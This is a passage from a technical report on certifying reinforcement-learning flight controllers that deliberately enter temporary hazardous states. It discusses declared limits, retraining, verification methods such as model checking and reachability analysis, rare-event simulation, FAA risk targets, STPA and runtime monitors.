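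A declaration also helps engineers decide where to check the simulator most carefully. An error in the modelled engine response may hardly matter in level flight, but matter a great deal during the seconds when the agent needs the engines to escape. The researchers require safeguards at levels B and A that recognise when the aircraft isn't performing as expected. Those safeguards will work better if their designers know which manoeuvres leave the least room for error.

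Retraining creates a harder problem, because the evidence behind a declaration applies to only one trained policy. Changing the discount factor was enough to make the crossing agent enter a hazard it had previously avoided. After retraining, an agent might stay longer in a declared state, leave it by a different route, or enter one that nobody has declared. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a general mismatch between machine learning, where developers repeatedly revise a system as data comes in, and aviation standards, which require them to complete and document one phase at a time. An operator that retrained every month could spend most of its time preparing declarations.

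Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept this cost for dangerous applications. At level A, any change to the model requires a new certification. At level B, retraining also requires one, but the applicant can certify an extension to new situations separately if it shows that the existing behaviour hasn't changed. At level C, the applicant runs extensive robustness tests. At level D, it only has to declare that the update won't hinder any existing function. The researchers also count changes to hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose for training, among the most far-reaching modifications, which seems right because the discount factor is one of them.

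The proposal's weak point is at levels C and D. A retrained agent can start entering a new temporary bad state and still do everything it did before, possibly better. The applicant could then truthfully declare that no function has suffered, and the certifier wouldn't learn about the new state. The proposal would be better if it required a new declaration whenever the agent's route changes, even if its results don't.

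Regions and limits make this less work than a list of individual states would. If the certifier has accepted up to eight seconds below the stall speed at a safe height, the same limit can be used to test the next policy. The applicant still has to measure again how often the agent gets out safely, but the two parties don't have to decide again what is tolerable.

#### Interrupted manoeuvres

A pilot who sees the aircraft roll upside down may well switch the system off, and an air traffic controller may halt a descent that passes too close to another aircraft. These reactions would be sensible given what each person saw, but they could make the situation worse.

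The evidence that people do this comes mainly from other fields. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people using AI agents for tasks on websites sometimes stopped the agents to prevent mistakes, especially when the users feared an irreversible mistake or had already had to repeat the task because of earlier errors. The comparison is loose because pilots have much better training and much less time, but a dive towards the ground certainly looks irreversible too.

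*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers also have to decide whether an interrupted agent stops at once, finishes its current step or undoes what it has done. A stalled aircraft can't undo its loss of height, and stopping at once may be the worst choice. Engineers can partly prepare an agent for interruptions, and *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this for drones.

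A declaration in a certifier's files doesn't help the pilot, and the tables in the Delft framework don't require the applicant to tell the crew. Telling them also carries a risk, because a crew that expects the agent to dive during a recovery may not intervene when a fault causes the dive.

The declared limits offer a partial solution. If the crew knows that a normal recovery takes no more than eight seconds and 1,000 feet, it can leave the agent alone within those limits and take over beyond them. The crew also needs to practise taking over at that point, since the usual response may be wrong there. The applicant has to set the limits low enough that a pilot who takes over then still has the height and time to recover by hand.

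## Finding the states before deployment

An applicant can declare only the bad states it knows about, and training doesn't produce a list of them. To find them, the applicant has to record the finished policy's actions and also work out where those actions lead, which is much harder.

### What the actions alone can show

Van Wesel and Goodloe explain in their NASA memorandum why checking a sequence of actions takes a model of the environment as well as the policy. An examiner can extract the state-to-action mapping of a frozen policy that makes no random choices, and use it to check requirements of the form "never take this action in any of these states". The mapping may show that an agent lowers the nose at 100 knots, but not whether the aircraft is then flying at 110 knots or 90. Without a model, the examiner would have to assume that any state could follow any action, and so treat every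 sequence as possible. Some learning algorithms already use a model, and van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that the others learn one during training.

Their automatic gearbox has requirements of both kinds:

| Requirement | What an examiner needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Never shift down from first gear or up from fifth | The state-to-action mapping |
| Never shift twice in immediate succession, and leave a minimum number of steps between shifts | The order of the agent's actions, from a model or from watching it run |
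| Keep the engine at or below 6,000 RPM, and at or above 1,000 RPM except in first gear | The mapping and a model of the car |

The gearbox controller divides the engine speed by 500. If it stores the result and the road speed as whole numbers, there are fewer than 2,000 combinations of engine speed, road speed and gear for road speeds up to 30 metres per second. A computer could check the first requirement in all of them almost instantly.

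That check would miss a temporary bad state. Suppose the agent holds second gear until the engine briefly passes 6,000 RPM, and then shifts up. Since the reward favours fast acceleration, this could well be worth doing unless the designer penalises it. The mapping for second gear contains only "stay" and "shift up", both legal. The danger is the engine speed reached by staying too long, and the mapping doesn't include the results of actions.

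The mapping is also only as precise as the states. Engine speeds of 5,760 and 5,990 RPM count as the same state, so the agent takes the same action at both, although only the second is about to exceed the 6,000 RPM limit. The memorandum assumes that the sensors are accurate to within 5%, so at a reading of 5,760 the engine may already be over the limit.

#### From "never" to 1 in 100,000

An action's effect on a real engine is uncertain, so van Wesel and Goodloe restate the limit as a probability. The chance that the gearbox takes the engine over 6,000 RPM must be at most 1 in 100,000.

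The limit has no stated period, so it is unclear how much risk it allows. Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips a year with 100 gear shifts on each. If the limit applies to each shift, the engine could exceed 6,000 RPM about once a year. If it applies to each trip, the engine could do so about once a century.

The applicant would need about 300,000 independent random trials without a failure to demonstrate such a small probability with 95% confidence. With an accurate model, the applicant can calculate the probability instead. Van Wesel and Goodloe proposed this for the gearbox but didn't carry it out.

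### Writing down the way out

Engineers use *temporal logic* to write requirements about order and timing. For a bad region that the agent must leave within t seconds, they could write

G(bad → F≤t ¬bad) ∧ G(¬fatal)

G means "at every moment from now on", F≤t means "at some moment within the next t seconds", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever the agent enters the bad region, it leaves within t seconds, and that it never enters a fatal state. Without the second condition, a crash could count as leaving the region, because an aircraft that hits the ground is no longer flying below its stall speed.

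The formula still has a loophole. An agent could spend eight seconds in a stall, recover for a tenth of a second and stall again, indefinitely, without breaking an eight-second limit. Requiring it to stay out for another u seconds closes the gap:

G(bad → F≤t G≤u ¬bad)

A limit on lost height requires the model to have another variable that stores the height at which the stall began, because the current height alone doesn't show how much the aircraft has lost. The ban on undeclared bad regions also needs its own formula, since an agent could satisfy every formula about stalls while flying too close to another aircraft.

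When outcomes depend on chance, engineers can include probabilities in the requirements. For example, they can use *probabilistic computation tree logic* to require that from every bad state the agent reaches, the probability of leaving within eight seconds is at least 99.9%. This is stricter than requiring 99.9% on average over all flights, because thousands of easy recoveries could keep the average that high even if the agent usually failed to recover from one particular bad state.

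### Checking small models exactly

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that works through a model's states and calculates the probability of satisfying such a requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial on one called Storm. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC connects Storm to a trained policy. COOL-MC begins in the starting state, looks up the policy's action, and adds to the model only the states that can follow that action. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more to add.

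For the three-step crossing with a 1% chance of an accident at each step, this produces a chain from the entrance to the far side, with a branch to an accident at every step. The checker would calculate a 97.03% chance of getting across and a 2.97% chance of an accident. The chain for a policy that stays out would contain no hazardous steps.

This is very close to what an applicant needs for a declaration. If engineers label the bad states beforehand, the finished chain shows which of them the policy can enter. It includes states that the agent reaches only once in a million flights, which a map of the most common states would leave out. But it doesn't flag a bad state that nobody labelled.

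The method becomes impractical when there are too many states. If one aircraft has the ten billion combinations mentioned earlier, a second aircraft raises that to 10²⁰. Building only the reachable part helps, but gusts and sensor errors can make many states reachable. The requirement can also add states. At ten decisions per second, a checker that tracks an eight-second limit may need up to 80 copies of each bad state, one for each possible time since entry. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that combining a model with a temporal-logic requirement can produce a model exponentially larger than the original.

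### Checking neural networks

Verification tools check a whole region of inputs at once, because neural networks accept continuous inputs and an examiner can't go through the states one by one. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. The tool either finds a sensor reading within the expected noise that would make the network output "forward", or proves that none exists.

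These checks of single decisions are the most mature, but they have the same weakness as a mapping. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

Some tools find the whole region of inputs for which the network picks a particular action. An engineer could use one to find where an aircraft's agent lowers the nose below 2,000 feet, and then examine what happens. On VCAS, a small benchmark for avoiding collisions between aircraft, an exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes. A faster method, based partly on random sampling, found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds. On three other control problems, the fast methods found between 75% and 90%. They help engineers decide where to look, but an applicant who declared only what these methods found could leave out a quarter of the region.

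#### Many decisions in a row

To check several decisions, a tool can join copies of the network together, one for each time step, with the environment's equations in between. The computation needed can grow very quickly with the number of decisions. In a common type of network, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) explains that checking t decisions raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. For a network with 40 neurons, one decision has up to about a trillion combinations, and fifty decisions have up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 603 digits. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but they can't keep up with this growth as more decisions are added.

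In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another. The craft's speed limit falls as it gets closer, to about 0.2 metres per second at the end. They trained networks of various sizes and ran 4,000 trials with each. One network docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of trials. A larger network did both every time, although 4,000 successes are consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,300.

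Docking took at least 50 steps on average, too many for joining copies together. Mandal and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a *certificate*, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most 1 where the craft starts and above 1 in every unsafe state, and it must fall at each step until the craft reaches its goal. If these conditions hold, the craft can't enter an unsafe state and must eventually dock. The tool has to check only one step at a time, but for all the states the certificate covers.

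When a check failed, they retrained both the certificate and the controller on the counterexamples. The proof therefore applies to the retrained controller, and an applicant who wanted to examine a finished policy would have to keep that policy fixed. Within the 12-hour limit, a single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 metres from the centre in each direction. Five certificates in sequence, each with its own controller, covered 11 metres in a little over nine hours.

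An applicant could adapt this method to a temporary bad state by treating the bad region as the start and all safe states outside it as the goal. But the certificate would prove only that the agent gets out eventually. In this study, the number had to fall by at least one ten-millionth per step, so a fall from 1 to 0 could take ten million steps and still meet the requirement. Proving that an aircraft leaves a stall within eight seconds would require a much larger minimum fall per step, which would probably be harder to achieve.

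#### Following a set of states

*Reachability analysis* handles time limits more directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A tool takes a region of possible states and calculates a second region guaranteed to contain every state that could come next. It repeats this for as many steps as the examiner needs. If none of the regions contains a fatal state, the policy is safe in the model for that long. Proving that the agent leaves a stall in time requires the whole region to be outside the stall by the deadline.

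The tool deliberately makes the regions too large, and the excess grows with each step. If the airspeed is initially known to within 1 knot and the uncertainty grows by 10% per step, it reaches 2.6 knots after 10 steps and about 117 after 50. By then the tool can't show that the aircraft is flying at all. An overlap with the stall region also doesn't show that the policy can cause a stall, because the overlap may come from the excess alone.

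Engineers can also work backwards from a dangerous region to find the states that lead there. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish states from which the system *may* reach a region from those where it *must*, whatever the disturbances. The Delft proposal does not define "nearly fatal", but it could use the term for any state from which the policy may reach a fatal one within, say, two seconds. The applicant would still have to justify the two seconds and the gust size it assumes.

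Akinwande and colleagues combined forward and backward analysis so that the two met partway. For a simple car model, this checked each property roughly four to eight times as fast as forward analysis alone. For a model of an aircraft's attitude, the combined method helped to prove that the system avoided unsafe states but took longer to prove that the system reached its goal. Their controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller rather than by reinforcement learning, which may have made them easier to verify.

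An older experiment used controllers that did learn by reinforcement. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained a small racing car to steer around a hallway corner using a laser scanner. They then checked whether the car would always stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls during a seven-second run. To do this, they had to divide the 20-centimetre starting line into sections of half a centimetre or less and check each one separately. For the slowest controller, checking 40 sections took more than ten days of computing in total, although several checks could run at once.

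| Study | System | Property | Run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car with 4 state variables, 50 steps | Reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states | 4 to 7 minutes per property | Verified |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aircraft attitude with 6 state variables, 10 steps | Same | 1 to 3 hours per property | Verified |
| Mandal and colleagues | Spacecraft with 4 state variables | Docks and avoids unsafe states | Just over 9 hours for the largest area, including training | Verified after retraining |
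| Ivanov and colleagues | Racing car with 4 state variables and 21 laser readings, 7 seconds | Stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls | 1 to 6 hours per section of the starting line | 10 of 12 controllers verified |

These systems are all far simpler than an airliner. The racing car's scanner has 1,081 rays, and the tool could handle only about 40. A basic model of a rigid aircraft has 12 state variables, before adding engines or weather. An eight-second stall recovery at ten decisions per second takes 80 steps. That is twice as many variables and eight times as many steps as the attitude problem, which took hours. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) counts reachability analysis among the more scalable ways to verify a learned policy, but *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes it as limited for systems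 with many variables or long time horizons. For now, an applicant could use it on a simplified model of a single manoeuvre, but not on a whole flight.

### Searching large simulators

For larger systems, the practical option is to run the policy in a simulator and look for bad states. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry uses this approach widely because it scales, although it can't give a formal guarantee.

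*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures with a second program that controls disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. The program receives a reward for making the policy fail, and a larger one if the disturbances that caused the failure were likely. It learns from each run, so it can find a plausible accident much sooner than random testing would. Researchers have used the method to test the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

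A search for crashes could easily overlook a temporary bad state, since the agent usually gets out of it. The applicant should therefore count other events as failures as well:

- the agent enters a bad region that nobody has declared
- it stays in a declared region beyond the time limit
- it loses more height than the declaration allows

Each has a useful measure of how close the agent came to failure. Under an eight-second limit, a run that spends 7.9 seconds in a stall almost fails, so the search can try small variations on it. The search should also vary the starting conditions, because a policy may enter a bad state from an unusual position without any disturbance. The York vehicle, for example, broke its limits when testers started it close to the obstacle.

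A search that finds nothing only weakly supports the declaration, because it may have concentrated on one kind of failure and missed another. A certifier would need to know which disturbances the program controlled, how many runs it made, and whether it could find faults that engineers had planted.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods, including formal proofs, give results about a model or simulator. Ivanov and colleagues tested how well their results carried over by running their controllers in a real hallway, where reflective surfaces on the walls sometimes made the laser scanner miss obstacles. The ten verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall when most of these surfaces were covered, but only 64 when the surfaces were exposed. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs, while one that the tool had failed to verify crashed in only two.

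The proofs were correct for a hallway where the scanner always works, but in the real hallway it didn't. The real hallway was also fairly simple and had the same dimensions as the model, so a larger gap between model and reality seems likely for an aircraft in a stall, where the airflow is much harder to predict.

Using the same simulator for training and verification is especially risky. In the earlier example, the agent learned to cross because the chance of an accident in its simulator was 0.1% per step instead of 1%. A model checker using the same simulator would calculate a 0.3% chance of an accident for the whole crossing, about a tenth of the true figure, and the applicant would understate the risk when declaring the detour. A separately built model might expose the mistake.

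Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that a model learned from the agent's experience depends heavily on how well the training environment represents the real one. The agent will also have the least data on the states it seldom visits, which may include the most dangerous ones. If an agent has entered a particular stall 1,000 times and always recovered, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, 300 times the gearbox's limit.

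Engineers can allow for some errors by giving the checker a range instead of a single figure. Storm supports such models, as Volk and colleagues describe. If the chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 1% per step, the chance for the whole crossing is between about 0.3% and 3%, and the certifier can use the higher figure. In reachability analysis, engineers can allow for larger disturbances. In both methods, a wider range makes the result more trustworthy but the requirement harder to prove, and it doesn't cover errors from sources nobody thought of, such as a shiny wall.

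### Finding out why the policy goes there

Once the applicant knows that the agent enters a bad state, the certifier will want to know whether it had a reasonable alternative. For a small model, a checker can calculate the lowest probability of entering that state under any policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* compares policies with best achievable figures of this kind. Suppose an agent enters a stall in 30% of simulated runs. If the lowest possible figure is also 30%, no policy could have made the stall less likely. If it is zero, the agent could have avoided the stall, and it entered because of either its reward or a mistake in its learning.

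To distinguish these, an engineer can compare the expected consequences of entering the bad state and staying out. The engineer runs the simulator twice from the same starting point, once with the policy's action and once with the alternative, and adds up each part of the reward separately. If entering scores higher mainly because it saves time, the certifier can object. If staying out scores higher, the agent has made a mistake. The comparison is less reliable if the simulator is inaccurate.

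Another option is to train a decision tree to imitate the network, using a method called Viper that Landers and Doryab describe. An examiner could then read the conditions under which the tree enters a bad state. Viper gives most weight to states where the best action is worth much more than the worst. This makes sense for performance, but the two options in the crossing example differ by only 0.72, so the tree might get that choice wrong. A proof about the tree also doesn't apply to the network, so it would cover the aircraft's behaviour only if the applicant used the tree to control the aircraft.

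*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines model checking with an analysis of which neurons tend to be active together. This might help an engineer find the parts of a network involved in a dangerous decision, but it would be much less useful to a certifier who wants to know whether the agent took the risk out of necessity or just to save time.

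## Judging the risk of a declared state

An applicant might declare that its agent sometimes lets an airliner fly too slowly for a few seconds. To judge the risk, a certifier needs to know how often the agent enters the state, how long it stays, how severe the worst outcome is, how likely the agent is to fail to leave the state, and who else is in danger in the meantime. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues similarly suggest describing the risks of reinforcement learning in general by type, source, target, severity, frequency and timing. For a state meant to be temporary, the chance of a failed exit should be listed separately.

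### From entries to accidents

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent lets the airliner drop below its minimum safe speed once in every 1,000 flight hours, and fails to regain speed in 1 of every 10,000 entries. The rate of failed exits is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

An airline with 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one failed exit about every 11 years.

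The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on system failures in large aeroplanes, gives the failure probabilities the agency normally accepts. An applicant may use another method to show that a design is safe.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | At most 1 in 100,000 |
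| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | At most 1 in a billion |

The failed exit just meets the objective for a hazardous failure, but if it means a crash, it is 100 times too frequent. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, explains where the limit for catastrophic failures comes from. It started from a target of one serious accident per 10 million hours from all of an aeroplane's systems together, a rate that crashes from the single manoeuvre in the example would reach on their own. It then assumed, arbitrarily, that about 100 different failure conditions could cause such an accident, and gave each an equal share of the target.

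Entering the declared state needs a severity rating too, and an applicant who reports only the failed exits leaves it out. An airliner below its minimum safe speed has lost some of its safety margin even if it always recovers. One entry per 1,000 hours would be acceptable for a slight loss of margin, but 100 times too frequent for a significant loss and 10,000 times too frequent for a large one.

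The FAA also doesn't let applicants average a risk confined to one phase of flight over the whole flight. Suppose flights last five hours on average and the agent flies too slowly only during the approach. It then does so on one flight in 200, and fails to recover on one flight in 2 million. The FAA's method counts each flight as one hour, which gives one failure per 2 million hours. That is five times the original rate of one per 10 million hours, and it no longer meets the objective for a hazardous failure.

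#### Time in the state

The longer the agent stays in the state, the more likely it is that something else will break before it gets out. Suppose the agent enters the state once in 1,000 flight hours and needs the automatic throttle to regain speed, and the throttle fails once in 100,000 hours. If each stay lasts eight seconds, the throttle will fail during a stay about once in 45 billion flight hours. With hour-long stays, this happens about once in 100 million flight hours, which is ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

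Even the smaller figure might not be enough. Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Once an agent has slowed the aeroplane down, a broken throttle alone may be enough to crash it. The FAA makes an exception when the failure matters only in extremely rare circumstances, but entering the slow state once per 1,000 hours is far too common for that. The agent would need another way to regain speed, such as enough height to dive.

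The applicant could argue that the pilots would push the throttle levers forward by hand. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so the applicant would instead have to show that pilots would recognise the problem and have time to act.

### How many entries to simulate

To show with 95% confidence that the exit fails in at most 1 of 10,000 entries, an applicant needs n independent entries without a failure, where

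(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n of about 30,000. If one exit fails during the test, the applicant needs about 47,000 entries in total. To meet the objective for a catastrophic failure at the same entry rate, the exit could fail at most once in a million entries. Showing that would take about 3 million entries without a failure.

The airline in the example would need 33 years to reach 30,000 entries, so the applicant has to use a simulator. Simulating complete flights would take 30 million flight hours, but starting each run shortly before the agent enters the state is much quicker. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar shortcut for cars, where engineers assume a dangerous scenario has occurred and simulate the next few seconds.

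The starting conditions, including the aircraft's weight, its height and the weather, have to match those from which the agent really enters the state. They also have to vary, because if the policy is frozen and the simulator has no random effects, 30,000 runs from the same start will all produce the same result.

Even well-designed runs give a poor estimate of risk if the simulator is inaccurate. For example, if a simulated aircraft regains speed too easily, extra runs can't correct the error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises researchers who report failure rates without evidence that the results reflect what would happen on the road.

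### Making rare failures common

The stress tests in the previous section look for individual failures, but estimating how often failures occur is a separate problem, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out. An applicant who finds one failed exit after a long search knows that failure is possible, but not whether to expect it once in a thousand entries or once in a billion.

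*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for this. Suppose a strong gust hits the aircraft in 1 of 1,000 entries, and the exit fails in a tenth of those cases. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Engineers could simulate 2,000 entries with a gust in half of them, and about 100 exits would fail. Gusts are 500 times as common in the simulator as in reality, so each of these failures counts as 1/500, or 0.002:

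100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 1/10,000

Ordinary simulation would need about a million entries to produce 100 failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the same technique for encounters between aircraft, where engineers generate more of the encounters likely to end in a near collision. Choosing what to make more common can be difficult, and engineers sometimes improve the choice over several rounds of simulation.

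The method works badly if the engineers overlook a cause of failure. Suppose the exit also fails in 1 of 10,000 entries because of a faulty speed sensor, with no gust involved. The 1,000 runs without a gust have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, so the engineers would most likely miss it and report half the true rate. Their estimate would still look precise because it was based on 100 failures from gusts.

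*Subset simulation* divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the agent normally regains speed within five seconds, engineers might find that a tenth of stays in the state last more than 8 seconds, a tenth of those last more than 12, a tenth of those last more than 16, and a tenth of those end in a failed exit. The estimated probability of a failed exit is the product of these fractions, 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, and each later stage starting from states reached in the one before, this takes about 4,000 runs. The method suits a temporary bad state because engineers can measure how far an exit has gone wrong. But the estimate would leave out a collision with another aircraft in the third second, because that accident doesn't pass through any of these stages.

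Statisticians can bound the error of such estimates, even weighted ones, but only for causes of failure that the simulator includes. The applicant therefore first needs a good list of the ways an exit can fail.

### Looking for causes with STPA

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for compiling such a list. Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, and that broken parts are only one cause. This makes it a good fit for a learned policy, which can cause an accident with all its hardware working. For the slow airliner, the five steps might go as follows:

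1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the death of people on board. The hazard is a speed and height from which the aircraft can't recover.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The agent moves the elevator and throttle, the sensors report speed and height, and the pilots can switch the agent off.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The agent might fail to add power, add it in the wrong situation, add it too late, or stop too soon.
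4. **Find out why these could happen.** For example, ice on a sensor might make the speed look higher than it is.
5. **Write safety requirements.** The agent must not slow down below 5,000 feet, or when two speed sensors disagree.

The usual STPA diagram covers the finished system, so it leaves out the choice of reward and discount factor. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagram to the development process, including the data, and tries this on an automatic emergency braking system. An analyst could use the extended diagram to trace a dangerous descent back to a penalty that was too low.

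Risk assessment is slow. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a reinforcement learning algorithm for injecting insulin. The analysis took meetings every two weeks from February to August 2023, even though the algorithm was still at the research stage and the analysts didn't consider how a clinic would operate it.

#### Adapting it to a learned policy

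Ordinary STPA relies on engineers identifying separate control functions, but a neural network that flies a whole mission has no separate part for avoiding obstacles. *RL-STPA* therefore splits the mission into phases. The agent learns the whole task as usual, and engineers then test each phase in isolation.

Engineers systematically disturb each phase to find where the policy fails, for instance by adding sensor noise, delaying the controls by up to five time steps, or adding wind of up to 40 miles per hour. They can then limit the conditions in which the policy may operate, or change the reward and the training conditions. If they retrain the agent, they repeat the analysis on the new policy.

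The team behind the method, most of them at Michigan Technological University and the US Army, tried it on a simulated delivery drone. The drone had to take off, fly through a forest and land its package within 0.5 metres of the target, while staying at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. It trained for 20 million time steps. The published results cover the middle phase, avoiding trees, with 20 runs in each condition:

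| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

The team concluded that the drone was safe to deploy among obstacles like those in training and in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is hard to accept because one run in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. Even in still air with a single tree, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the team had listed as a hazard.

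They then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but the paper doesn't report the results. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides by the same team, reports that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides don't give the number of runs or how close the retrained drone came to the trees. Unlike the later paper, they attribute the original drone's 55% success rate to heavy wind instead of medium wind, and show that drone keeping its distance in still air.

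The team acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to find every way of failing, relies on experts to choose the phases, takes a lot of computing, and assumes the simulator is realistic. It also finds correlations between conditions and failures more easily than it finds the causes of failures.

#### Would testing by phase expose a temporary bad state?

Engineers can detect a temporarily bad state if they measure more than the outcome. The drone's close passes in still air were visible only because the team recorded its distance from the tree as well as its success rate. As with the York vehicle, the study didn't test whether the close passes were a learned shortcut or just clumsy flying.

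Testing by phase works less well when the bad state is in one phase and the benefit is in the next. Suppose an agent dives steeply at the end of the cruise to start its approach sooner. A test of only the cruise would show a dive with no apparent purpose, and might end before the agent levels out. A test of the approach that starts at a standard height and speed would never include the dive. Engineers could avoid much of this problem by starting each test from positions that the agent reached in complete flights and continuing until it has left any bad state.

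The drone team also worked out its phases from successful missions. A rare emergency manoeuvre, such as recovering from a stall, might not appear in any of them.

STPA's definition of a hazard also doesn't suit states that are both undesirable and necessary, such as a descent to recover from a stall. Under that definition, a hazard should be a state that engineers never want the system to be in, and not one that it normally needs to do its job. If analysts leave the descent off the list of hazards, nobody examines how it could go wrong, and if they include it, the obvious requirement is to ban it. The best solution is probably to list a breach of the declared limits as the hazard, such as descending for more than eight seconds.

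A standard question in STPA is what happens if an action stops too soon or goes on too long. It suits these manoeuvres well because it leads analysts to consider a pilot or runtime monitor cutting the recovery short, which a count of the agent's own failures would leave out.

### When the neighbours bear the risk

One agent's temporary bad state can immediately endanger others, as when aircraft A descended past aircraft C to get clear of aircraft B in the earlier example. Counting only A's flights understates the risk. Suppose every aircraft in a region uses the same agent, and each passes too close to a neighbour once per 1,000 flight hours. On average, each aircraft will also be the neighbour once per 1,000 hours. Its passengers therefore experience two encounters in that time, and a failure rate that appears to be one per 10 million hours is actually two per 10 million. If only one airline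 uses the agent, other airlines' passengers bear part of the risk without any benefit. In its guidance, the FAA tells applicants to consider people outside the aeroplane, but its examples are ground crew and mechanics, not passengers in another aircraft.

Two agents may also enter bad states at the same time. If A and C each independently spend one minute per 1,000 hours in such a manoeuvre, the chance that C is also manoeuvring at some point during A's minute is about 1 in 30,000. But if both are reacting to the same thunderstorm, an overlap could be quite likely. A's agent may have learned to descend past neighbours that fly straight and level, which C would no longer be doing.

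Interactions between aircraft are hard to simulate. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which concerns self-driving cars, rare-event simulations often use simplified models of chance that can make interactions less realistic. If the simulator keeps C on a fixed course, the results will omit cases where C's collision-avoidance system tells its crew to descend at the same moment as A. Ribeiro and colleagues would require the applicant to define the expected interactions with other agents. Reporting the risk separately for each aircraft would also help a certifier see who bears it.

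### A choice that repeats itself

Failure rates are arguably the wrong tool for judging the risk of a declared state, because the agent enters it on purpose. The FAA defines a failure as an event that stops a component from working as intended, and an agent that enters a declared state is working as intended. Even if the policy is a design mistake, the FAA doesn't count that as a failure. For complex systems, its guidance deals with design mistakes mainly by checking how engineers develop the system, with stricter checks when the possible consequences are more severe.

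The objection is partly right. When a pump wears out on one aircraft, the pumps on the others usually keep working, but a frozen policy with no random choices makes the same decision on every aircraft in the same conditions. A second computer running the same policy is no backup, because it would make the same decision.

An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose 99% of entries into the state happen in mild weather, where the exit fails once in 100,000 times, and 1% happen in severe icing, where it fails once in 111. The average is about 1 in 10,000, but an airline that enters the state only in severe icing has about 90 times that failure rate, and will have it every winter until someone changes the policy.

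Under the FAA's guidance, if an aeroplane's design allows for a condition such as landing in very poor visibility, the applicant should usually assume that the condition will occur. If the agent flies too slowly on every landing in thick fog, the applicant can't normally use the rarity of fog to lower the estimated risk, so the relevant figure is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. However, the FAA publishes standard probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have good data.

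The calculation is still useful, because the weather and equipment vary even if the policy doesn't. The applicant should do it separately for each set of conditions in which the agent enters the state, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Unlike a pump wearing out, entering a state deliberately is a choice, so its risk can be compared with the risk of staying out. If staying out would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the ground, an agent that enters the state and fails to get out 1 time in 10,000 has made the flight ten times safer. If staying out carried no such danger, entering adds the full 1 in 10,000 risk.

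## Safeguards while the system runs

If an agent fails to leave a declared state once in 10,000 entries, it will eventually fail in service. Engineers can prepare for that failure with a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches the running system and warns, blocks or takes over. For most hazards the monitor should act as early as possible, but with a temporary bad state, acting early can prevent a manoeuvre that would have ended well, and acting a few seconds later can interrupt it at the worst point.

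### Removing unsafe actions

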